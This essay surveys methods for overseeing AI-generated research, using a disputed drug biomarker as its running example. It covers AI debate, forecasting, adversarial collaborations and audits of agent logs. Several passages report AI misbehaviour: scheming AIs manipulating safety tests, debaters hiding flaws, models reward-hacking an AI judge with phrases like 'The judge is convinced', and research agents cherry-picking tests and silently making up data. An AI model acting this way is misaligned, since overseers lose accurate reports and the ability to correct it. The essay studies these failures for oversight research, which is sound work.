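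An experiment by Goel and colleagues provides some support for this approach. They trained a model only on medical research goals, and its plans for machine-learning research scored 15% higher than the original model's, so it had learned something about planning that wasn't specific to medicine. But AI judges scored the plans using the same kind of rubric in both fields. The experiment shows that skill can carry over between subjects, but not that it can carry over from settled questions to disputed ones, which is harder.

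Bowkis and colleagues object that the value of training on an easier task depends on how closely that task is related to the real one. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only to predict their results. The developers couldn't check whether it had learned more unless they could already recognise a good honesty test.

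This objection is weaker when researchers can find out the answer later. For the protein, they could collect 50 past disputes over biomarkers that long trials eventually settled. They could train an AI on 40 of these and ask it to judge the other 10 from the evidence available at the time, making sure it had never seen their outcomes. If it got nine right, its opinion of the protein would deserve some weight, perhaps more than another specialist's. But those disputes ended because someone could run a decisive trial, and the AI might do worse on questions where nobody can.

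Whether an advanced AI is scheming may be a question of that kind. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI could manipulate the tests of how its behaviour carries over, and that a flawed safety assessment might leave no chance to try again. He also accepts that combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk is partly conceptual work. Even if Bowkis and colleagues are right, his experiments would be worth running because they could show that an AI's judgement does not carry over. A successful result would be harder to interpret, because nobody can test the final estimate in advance.

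Carlsmith's immediate goal is only for AI systems to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. But he notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and asks "according to who?" An AI trained to match the best users of one method might seem incompetent to the best users of another.

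## Can debate between AI systems settle a disputed claim?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Each tries to lead the judge to the weakest step in the other's argument. The method relies on the idea that a judge who can't check a whole research report may still be able to check one step of it. If it works, people could supervise research they could never check in full.

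### Narrowing the question

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a long piece of code for a company and claims it works. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes a single step, which relies on an external library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs.

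Debaters can work through a very large argument this way. Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for four levels. The full argument then has 10,000 claims at the bottom, but the debaters pick one claim at each level, so the judge decides only one of the 10,000. If the conclusion is false, at least one of the ten claims supporting it must be false, and an honest opponent will pick that one. The developers reward whichever AI wins, so both should learn that honest arguments win.

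All this assumes that the judge decides the last claim correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a function that answers any yes-or-no question and whose answers count as true. Bowkis and colleagues object that experts may disagree about the last claim too. In a debate over whether an AI is scheming, for example, the judge might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. A wrong decision could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

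In a debate over the imaginary drug trial, a good opponent would challenge whether the protein tracks nerve death rather than check the arithmetic. A specialist judge who thinks it does would probably side with the AI that wrote the report, and one who thinks the protein is debris would probably side with the opponent. The debaters would quickly find the right question, but the winner would depend largely on who was judging.

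### Weber's detectors before a judge

Suppose two AI systems had debated in 1974 whether Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves. The system arguing against him might have started with the error in Weber's computer program. Any programmer could have confirmed the error by reading the code, so debate would have worked well on that point. But the system defending Weber could have conceded the error and still maintained that he had detected the waves.

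The opponent would then have argued that Weber's apparatus had failed calibration. The defender's best reply would have been that the critics' electrical test pulses were not a fair substitute for a gravitational wave.

The judge then has to decide whether a bar that responds to an electrical pulse would respond the same way to a gravitational wave. A judge who trusted the accepted physics of the bars would say yes and rule against Weber. A judge who thought Weber might have found something physicists did not yet understand could say no. The debate would not settle the question that Collins and Franklin disagree about, which is how closely a test signal has to resemble a real one.

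A ruling against Weber would still have been reasonable, given the other evidence against him. But training an AI requires the judge to rule correctly, not just reasonably, every time the same question comes up. Otherwise the AI learns the judge's opinion of calibration, just as it would learn a grader's opinion of the protein.

### Judges who start with an opinion

A judge with strong opinions may ignore good arguments even when the experts agree. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested this with 68 judges, half of whom held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses and bacteria than surgical masks.

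In some sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question both. In the others, which used a comparison method called consultancy, the judge had only one adviser. The researchers chose the adviser's side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Each method had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
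|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The difference for sceptical judges could easily be due to chance. Mainstream judges gained more from debate partly because consultants often misled them. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. In a debate, a second AI can point out what the AI arguing for the wrong answer leaves out.

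Rahman and colleagues could score the judges because experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. The study therefore tests whether debate can bring biased people closer to an answer that experts accept, not what happens when the experts are divided. Nobody could run the same study on the protein claim, because there is no accepted answer to score the judges against.

### A tougher comparison

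People who consult an AI don't usually tell it which side to argue. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether simple kinds of help could improve on open consultancy when people knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI had answered three of the four correctly. All participants could question the AI, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers, a kind of debate without rebuttals. That half answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither group beat the AI's 75%. Reading both sides did seem to help on the questions the AI had got wrong.

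In the second study, 106 people each researched 48 questions online over several weeks, aiming for about 20 minutes per question. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate, so their results don't contradict Rahman and colleagues'. They do show how much depends on the comparison. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and about 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Suppose the consultant had been right three times out of four and the judges had reacted in the same way. Their accuracy would have been

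0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%,

slightly better than the 70.1% they achieved with debate. Consultancy and debate would draw level if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

Both comparisons are fair, but the consultants in them represent different AI systems. A consultant that argues for a random side represents an AI whose advice has nothing to do with the truth. Debate has a good record against this kind of consultant, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, partly because a lone consultant can obscure the evidence that would expose it. Open consultancy represents an AI that is honest and usually right, and simply deferring to such an AI is hard to beat. On a disputed claim, the overseer can't tell which kind of AI she has, because nobody can measure how often it is right about such claims.

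### Newer experiments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges, which asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments that most of them knew little about. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and judged it alone, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single consultant.

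The improvement with debate is unlikely to be luck, but it is less impressive than it looks because those judges started so low. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges discuss each debate, after giving some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When only one judge on a panel had the right answer, it gave that answer up 25.8% of the time. When only one had the wrong answer, it corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy. Discussion did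 help panels of seven judges drawn from five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

These were simple factual questions, and no specialists had checked the answers. Other experiments in 2026 used harder material. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind used scores from an AI judge to train models to solve mathematics problems. Models trained without an opponent learned to sway the judge with remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Training by debate reduced this cheating. An extra turn, in which the first AI answered its critic, was especially helpful when the judge was weakened. With that turn, the models became nearly as accurate as models trained with the normal judge and no reply.

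*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) comes closer to a real dispute by using only expert-level questions on which two AI advisers disagreed without being assigned sides. It compares debate with a discussion in which the advisers look for the answer together. This tests the reasonable worry that an AI with a fixed side in a debate can't admit when it has changed its mind.

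All these experiments need questions with known answers, and debate may work on them for a reason that doesn't apply to open disputes. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the COVID-19 claims, the debaters had sources that the judges had not read. If nobody knows whether the protein tracks nerve death, the debaters can organise the evidence for a judge, but they can't lead the judge to an answer they already know.

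### When neither debater can find the flaw

Even if a claim has a definite answer, a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in an argument so that nobody can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this "obfuscated arguments problem" with prime numbers. A computer can quickly tell that a huge number is not prime, but finding the numbers that divide it may be practically impossible. Suppose Alice, a debater, falsely claims that such a number is prime. She splits all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

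In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until a person judges the last one. Alice earns points only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she earns more for larger errors.

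With the ten ranges, Bob could say that each claim is 90% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so the best she can do is pick a claim that is probably true and on which Bob is off by 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and repeats this, he will be off by only about one point. Her reward shrinks towards nothing, so she gains little by hiding the flaw.

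But Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice by casting a little doubt on each of her claims. The method therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that the conclusion changes is never more than ρ × ε, even if the errors tend to happen together. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.)

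For example, suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a drug support it.

| Papers that support the drug | Papers that must be wrong to overturn the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 17 | About 4 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 |

If each supporting paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most about 4% in the first case but could be as high as 50% in the second. Prover-estimator debate would accept the first argument and reject the second, even if all 50 papers were right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the method can't distinguish a true but delicate argument from a false one.

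Stability doesn't solve the protein problem. The report's conclusion depends on one claim that half the specialists reject, which creates one large doubt rather than many small ones. If that claim has a 50% chance of being wrong, even an argument with ρ = 1 allows a 50% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler method with stronger guarantees. Alice again splits up her claim, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one part to dispute. Suppose she says that two-thirds of papers support the drug when at most half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive are not. Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of these at random, and about a 94% chance if he checks ten.

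Li and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that has to defend a modelling assumption in social science, the kind of choice that experts dispute. They suppose that people would accept the assumption if most of the correct papers in the field supported it. This rule makes the question easy to debate, but everyone has to agree to it beforehand. Scientists from a smaller school might refuse, since the larger school will usually have published more papers. The judge still has to decide whether each paper is correct, and the two schools may disagree about that for the same reason they disagree about the assumption.

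Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that debaters can consult but know nothing else about. They conclude that further progress requires dropping this assumption. A method might, for example, take into account which kinds of question people tend to get wrong.

### Debating old controversies

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on completed research, where the answer is now known. The same approach could be used to test whether debate works on disputes over method. Experimenters would collect controversies in which qualified scientists disagreed about a method until a test that didn't depend on it gave a clear answer. Biomarker disputes that long trials settled would qualify, but cold fusion would not, because it closed without a test that both sides accepted. Experimenters should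 choose cases so that the disputed method proved sound in about half of them. Otherwise, judges could do well by always siding with the sceptics.

The debaters and judges would see only the evidence that existed before the deciding test. The models' training data include the outcomes of many famous disputes, so the experimenters should choose obscure disputes or ones settled after the training data end. Specialists would often know the outcome too, so the judges could be scientists from neighbouring fields, half taught one school's reasoning and half the other's. Before any debate, the experimenters would check that the two groups disagreed.

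Each judge would then receive one of four kinds of help: the evidence alone, an AI that argues for the answer it prefers, one argument for each side without rebuttals, or a full debate. Comparing the last two would show whether rebuttals help. Comparing the full debate with the single AI would show whether debate works better than deferring to one adviser.

The experimenters should measure whether judges agree as well as whether they are right.

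| Result of the debates | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Both groups usually reach the right answer | Debate can overcome a dispute over method |
| Both groups agree but are often wrong | Debate persuades people without informing them |
| Each group mostly keeps its original view | Debate leaves the dispute where it was |

They should also give the last question from each debate to new judges from both schools. If these judges disagree about it as much as they do about the original claim, narrowing the question has not made it easier. This test would help show how often the parts of a hard research problem are easier to judge than the whole, which Bowkis and colleagues leave open.

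The main difficulty is finding enough disputes, because even a thousand judges of one controversy would reveal little about debate in general. If each method were tested on its own set of disputes and gave one verdict on each, experimenters would need about 160 disputes per method for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 55% to 70%. With 40, they could reliably detect only a rise of nearly 30 points or more. Using the same disputes for every method, with different judges, would help somewhat.

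Experimenters could also run debates on disputes that new data will soon settle. Many long medical trials have a scheduled end date, so experimenters could record the judges' verdicts on a disputed biomarker now and score them when the results arrive. The AI systems couldn't have memorised the answer, and the judges could be the specialists who disagree.

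## How can an overseer grade a claim without first settling the method?

An overseer has to grade the drug report before specialists agree about the protein. She can ask both schools to agree on a test, inspect how the AI agent did its work, score forecasts when results come in, and compare the experts' records. None of these steps will give her a complete grade, but each can show which parts of the report deserve trust.

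### Agreeing on a test in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree run a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method after growing frustrated with debates in which each side cited only the evidence that suited it. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the rivals first identify exactly where they disagree and what evidence would resolve it. They then gather that evidence and publish it together, whichever side it supports.

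The specialists could try this with the protein by agreeing to measure how quickly it disappears from patients' blood, which might take six months. If the drug is only helping the body to clear the protein, as the sceptics suspect, the protein should disappear faster in treated patients. If it disappears at the usual rate, the drug must be reducing the amount that enters the blood. That would rule out the sceptics' main explanation, but it wouldn't prove that fewer nerve cells are dying, because living cells might also be leaking less protein.

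Neuroscientists have tried a much larger version, known as Cogitate, with two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central role. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another, and its proponents place consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

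Proponents of both theories and a neutral group agreed beforehand on the predictions, what would count as failure and how to interpret each outcome. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

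| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | The front of the brain represents what a person sees | It distinguished faces from objects, but mostly not which way a face was pointing |
| Workspace | Activity at the front flares when a picture appears and again when it disappears | Many electrodes showed the first flare, but none of the 655 there showed the predicted pair |
| Workspace | The front briefly synchronises with areas that recognise faces and objects | The agreed measure did not support this, but a second, exploratory one did |
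| Integrated information | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | It did at 25 of 657 electrodes, which met the agreed criterion |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised while the picture is visible | They synchronised only briefly |

Weak equipment can't easily explain the missing second flare, because the same method detected such responses elsewhere in the brain. The missing synchrony is easier to explain away, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

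The neutral group declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Proponents of integrated information theory accepted that the results did not support their prediction about synchrony, but suggested the small number of electrodes might be responsible. They still thought the results as a whole favoured their theory. Proponents of the workspace theory published their own reading, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes.

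The collaborators had foreseen part of this problem. They could not directly test either theory's mathematical or computational core, so they tested claims about where and when the brain should be active. A theorist can revise such claims without giving up the core. The collaborators also lacked a formal way to combine results from different measurements. Another collaboration, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, plans to do this with a Bayesian comparison of the theories' registered predictions.

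The rivals may also test something unimportant. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* points out that an experiment on which every theory can make a prediction may test only a peripheral part of some theories. Those theories may need extra assumptions to make any prediction, which their proponents can abandon if the prediction fails.

The argument over consciousness has continued. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe a follow-up in monkeys and mice. In September 2026, The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) called the field's position an "impasse". In October, two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, asked in the journal *Neuron* whether such grand theories had earned their keep. Their answer was no, according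 to Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations seldom change sides. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. All had finished or nearly finished a project, so the sample leaves out people whose collaborations collapsed.

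Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, though some only under particular conditions. One participant learned that their own team's analytical choice had partly caused its conflict with an existing model. Learning this helps an overseer even if nobody concedes, because she then knows which choice to examine.

Adversarial collaborations are too slow and expensive for most AI-generated claims. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that each project takes years and covers only a few of the more than two dozen theories of consciousness. An overseer would do better to organise one for each disputed method than one for each claim. A single agreed study of the protein could help her judge every report that relies on it, although a drug that affects clearance differently might need its own test.

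### Inspecting the work behind the paper

An overseer can check much of what an agent did without taking a side on the protein. Suppose the laboratory measured forty proteins and the agent reported only the one that looked best. If the drug affected none of them, about two would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Both schools would want to know about the other thirty-nine, but the finished paper might not mention them.

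*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for four such problems in two systems that carry out machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task of classifying strings of coloured shapes, so that the systems could not have memorised the answers.

| Possible problem | What the systems did |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy tests | The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it saw earlier scores, and 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four tests on the list |
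| Training on the test data | Neither did so, but both sometimes used only part of the data or made up new data without saying so in the paper |
| Picking a flattering measure | Neither did so deliberately, but the order of the measures in the instructions affected Agent Laboratory's choice |
| Reporting whichever experiment did best on the test data | Both did |

To detect the last problem, Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from. Researchers should choose by performance on the training and validation data and save the test data for a final check. The team reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation performance had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

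The made-up data visibly affected the results. In some runs, Luo and colleagues had secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its twenty runs. The code showed that the system had not used the supplied data as instructed, but a reader might have taken the result for a breakthrough.

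Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to check a set of projects, half of them flawed, for all four problems. When it saw only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the code and the logs, which record what the system did at each step, it was right 74% of the time. It caught 78% of the flawed projects, up from 47%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones, down from 44%.

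When flaws are rare, a larger share of the auditor's flags are false. Suppose an overseer receives 1,000 projects, of which 100 are flawed. This auditor would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. If it read the papers alone, the figure would be about 10%, the same as flagging projects at random. The overseer should look at the code before concluding that a flagged project is flawed.

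The auditor and both systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones. Even a better auditor would be limited by the logs, which can show which proteins the agent tried but not whether the protein it chose tracks nerve death.

Newer agents also have trouble turning evidence into conclusions. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 203 life-science tasks and scored three skills separately. The models earned perfect scores in 60.8% of evaluations for recognising sound and faulty data, 34.2% for analysis and 0.6% for forming hypotheses. The last figure is so low partly because a perfect hypothesis also had to be original.

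In one task, the agents had to find regions of DNA carrying a chemical mark that spreads over long stretches. The software's default setting, which looks for narrow peaks, ran without an error and returned a complete-looking result, but it broke the long regions into fragments. Elsewhere, agents sometimes noticed a limitation but left it out of their conclusions. An overseer can look for such omissions by listing every problem mentioned in the logs and checking whether the final report addresses it.

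Huang and colleagues also included sound data, and agents lost points for rejecting it. Overseers should test their own auditors with both planted flaws, the equivalent of LIGO's fake signals, and sound work, because an auditor that objects to everything would appear excellent if tested only on flaws.

### Asking people to explain the work

Someone has to be able to explain what the logs and code mean. This is getting harder in AI development, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for such work understand it.

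Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, study it and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people would explain how the work was designed, what the code does and how they reached their conclusions. They could use AI to find and display documents, but not to answer questions. For each important topic, at least one person would have to give an adequate answer. Nobody would have to explain neural network behavior that no one in the field understands.

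A team could pass, pass with conditions or fail. Failure would pause the release of any system that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem, though the team could appeal. Individuals would face no punishment, so they should be less tempted to cram or cheat.

Auditors could check a sample of projects instead of all of them. If a fraction f of projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

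1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Sampling is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding one badly understood project.

Bodkin and colleagues have some evidence that people are paying less attention. In code submitted to open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for submissions that showed signs of AI use and by 54% for others. People may comment less for other reasons, and comment counts don't directly measure understanding. No laboratory has tried the audits yet, and auditors who depend on a developer for money or access may hesitate to fail it.

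An audit of the hospital group might reveal that nobody there knew how the agent had handled patients who dropped out, or knew that specialists disagree about what the protein measures. But a team could explain both points and still be wrong about what the protein measures. Passing an audit shows that people understand what they are relying on, which is useful to an overseer but doesn't confirm the claim.

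### Scoring forecasts

Scientists can learn which methods work by seeing which predictions come true. An overseer can do the same by asking specialists and AI systems to forecast an outcome that both schools accept as a fair measure, such as whether treated patients will walk better after five years. She can score the forecasts once the results are in, without first deciding who is right about the protein.

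The scoring rule should reward honesty. A common one, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (q − x)², where q is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a specialist privately thinks the drug has a 70% chance of success. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If she exaggerates and reports 95%, it rises to about 0.27. Someone who wants the lowest expected penalty should report what she really believes.

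Researchers have tested forecasts of this kind on replications. In a 2015 study, the economist Anna Dreber and colleagues let psychologists trade bets on whether findings from the Open Science Collaboration's project would replicate. The final prices predicted 71% of 41 results correctly, while a survey taken before trading was right 58% of the time. Only 16 of the 41 findings replicated, so always predicting failure would have been right 61% of the time, which makes the market's result less impressive. A 2021 analysis by Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. Market prices were right 73% of the time, and average survey answers tracked the results almost as well. Researchers evidently know something about which findings will replicate, and a simple survey captures much of what they know.

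These forecasters predicted whether a result would replicate, usually as judged by statistical significance. A forecaster could correctly predict that a second trial will find less protein and still know nothing about nerve cells, so the overseer has to choose an outcome that measures what she cares about.

The overseer also has to record every forecast in advance. Otherwise, an agent could make a thousand predictions and publicise only the fifty that came true. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a central repository where developers would register all AI-generated hypotheses. They also found that 12 leading models from four providers tended to produce similar hypotheses, so pooling many AI forecasts may remove random errors but leave errors the models share.

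Markets can reward good ideas before the outcome is known. If someone finds strong evidence that the protein is a poor guide to whether the drug works, she can bet against the drug, publish the evidence and profit as the price falls. Developers could train an AI similarly by rewarding arguments that move forecasters towards what eventually happens. But both methods depend on someone eventually finding out the answer. If traders expect that nobody ever will, they can profit only by guessing what other traders will think, so the price tracks opinion about the drug rather than whether it works.

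Scoring by outcomes also leaves out much of how science works. Researchers may spend years on a problem because they care about it, then report their failures so that others can learn from them. A developer can't easily train an AI to do this by rewarding successful predictions, and such rewards may teach it to avoid difficult questions or withhold useful knowledge. Rewarding it for pleasing reviewers has the problems described earlier. The overseer can at least give credit for a well-documented failure, so that an agent has less reason to hide one.

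### When no outcome arrives in time

The five-year trial will come too late for many decisions. Bisht and colleagues note that even an attempt to make a new material can take months, and scientists must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence. A faster test helps if both schools agree that it bears on the question. For instance, the specialists could forecast the result of the six-month clearance study, and the overseer could score their forecasts. This would show who understands how the body handles the protein, but not necessarily who is right about walking.

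An overseer with many claims but little money for testing can use a lottery. Forecasters give a probability for each of 200 claims. The overseer then picks ten at random, pays for good tests of those, and multiplies the rewards and penalties by twenty. Each claim has a one-in-twenty chance of being picked, so a forecaster's expected score is the same as if the overseer had tested all 200. Because forecasters don't know which claims she will pick, they have a reason to be honest about all of them.

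The ten results would also be evidence about the claims she did not test. If the forecasters did badly on the ten, she should trust their other forecasts less. But ten results are too few for a precise estimate, and she may need several rounds to build a useful record. The record also applies only to similar claims. Success at predicting six-month results in one disease is weak evidence that the forecasters can predict twenty-year results in another.

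Neither approach works if nobody can test any of the claims in time, or if the test would be dangerous, as with some questions about how a powerful AI would behave after release. The overseer can still collect opinions, but she should label them as opinions, not confirmation, and avoid using them as the reward when training an AI. If she has to act, she can prefer choices she can reverse, such as treating a few closely monitored patients.

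### Choosing between experts

Sometimes an overseer can't judge the evidence herself and has to decide which expert to believe. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to make that choice. The table applies them to a specialist who trusts the protein.

| Evidence | What the overseer could ask | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Can the specialist answer the sceptics' main objection? | A skilled debater may sound right when she is wrong |
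| Agreement from other experts | How many agree with her, and did they reach that view separately? | They may all have learned it from the same teacher |
| Assessments by outsiders, including credentials | What do statisticians and biochemists think of her work? | The assessors may belong to one of the schools |
| Interests and biases | Does she own a patent on the protein test? | Someone who stands to profit may still be right |
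| Track record | How often have her judgements of other biomarkers held up? | There may be few settled cases |

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. The forecasts described above would give the overseer such a record, while the debates in the previous section would help her only with the first row.

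Counting the experts who support a claim can overstate the evidence for it when some of them defer to others. Suppose an independent specialist supports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her support multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. Now suppose she has a student who always agrees with her. Once her view is known, the student's agreement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it doesn't change the odds.

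Weber's case shows how credibility can help. An outsider who couldn't judge his critics' test pulses could still have understood his group's four-hour clock error, which was a good reason to trust his other results less. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* defends trust based on credibility but also argues that experts on both sides of a dispute can be reasonable, so an overseer shouldn't assume that one side is incompetent.

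If both schools of specialists are careful, honest and equally experienced, these tests may not help the overseer much in choosing between them. AI advisers have the advantage that she can quickly build a long track record for them by asking hundreds of settled questions they have not seen before. But developers replace models often, and one version's record may not apply to the next.

### Grading the drug report

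The overseer can now separately answer the questions that a single grade would combine. She first reruns the agent's code and gets the reported result, that the protein rose 30% less in treated patients. She then asks for a list of defensible analyses that people from both schools have screened in advance. They accept three ways to handle patients who dropped out, two statistical models and four sets of background variables, which makes 24 combinations.

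| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the code reproduce the reported result? | Yes |
| How many defensible analyses keep it? | 21 of 24. The other three all assume that patients who left the drug group were getting worse quickly |
| Does the drug slow nerve death, by the standard of specialists who trust the protein? | Probably |
| Does it do so by the standard of specialists who reject the protein? | The trial does not show this |
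| Do treated patients walk better or live longer? | The trial was too short to tell |

The 21 analyses show that the protein result holds under most reasonable choices of method, not that the claim has an 88% chance of being true. The other three show that the overseer should find out what happened to the patients who left. She shouldn't average the two schools' answers, because "half confirmed" would hide the reason they disagree.

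If she also uses the grade to train the agent, she can reward it for reproducible code, for results that hold up under other defensible analyses, and for stating clearly that its conclusion depends on the protein. If she leaves the two schools' verdicts out of the reward, the agent will have less reason to adopt either school's opinion, although it could still learn to add unnecessary caveats.

The separate answers also help with decisions. Suppose specialists who trust the protein think there is an 80% chance that the drug helps patients, and those who reject it think there is a 20% chance. Giving the drug to everyone now, instead of waiting for the five-year trial, would add 100 points if the drug works and subtract 100 points for side effects and wasted money if it doesn't. The six-month clearance study would subtract 5 points, but it would add 40 if the drug works, because patients would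 probably get treatment sooner.

| Decision | Expected value at 80% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone now | 80 − 20 = +60 | 20 − 80 = −60 |
| Run the clearance study | 32 − 5 = +27 | 8 − 5 = +3 |

Both schools should prefer the study to waiting, so the report is enough for the overseer to approve it without deciding who is right. It isn't yet enough to justify giving everyone the treatment, because the schools disagree about whether that would do more good than harm.

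The answer depends on the stakes. If the drug were safer, and treating everyone with a drug that failed meant a loss of only 20 points, the sceptics' expected value would be 20 − 16 = +4. They could then support treatment while still thinking that the drug probably doesn't work.

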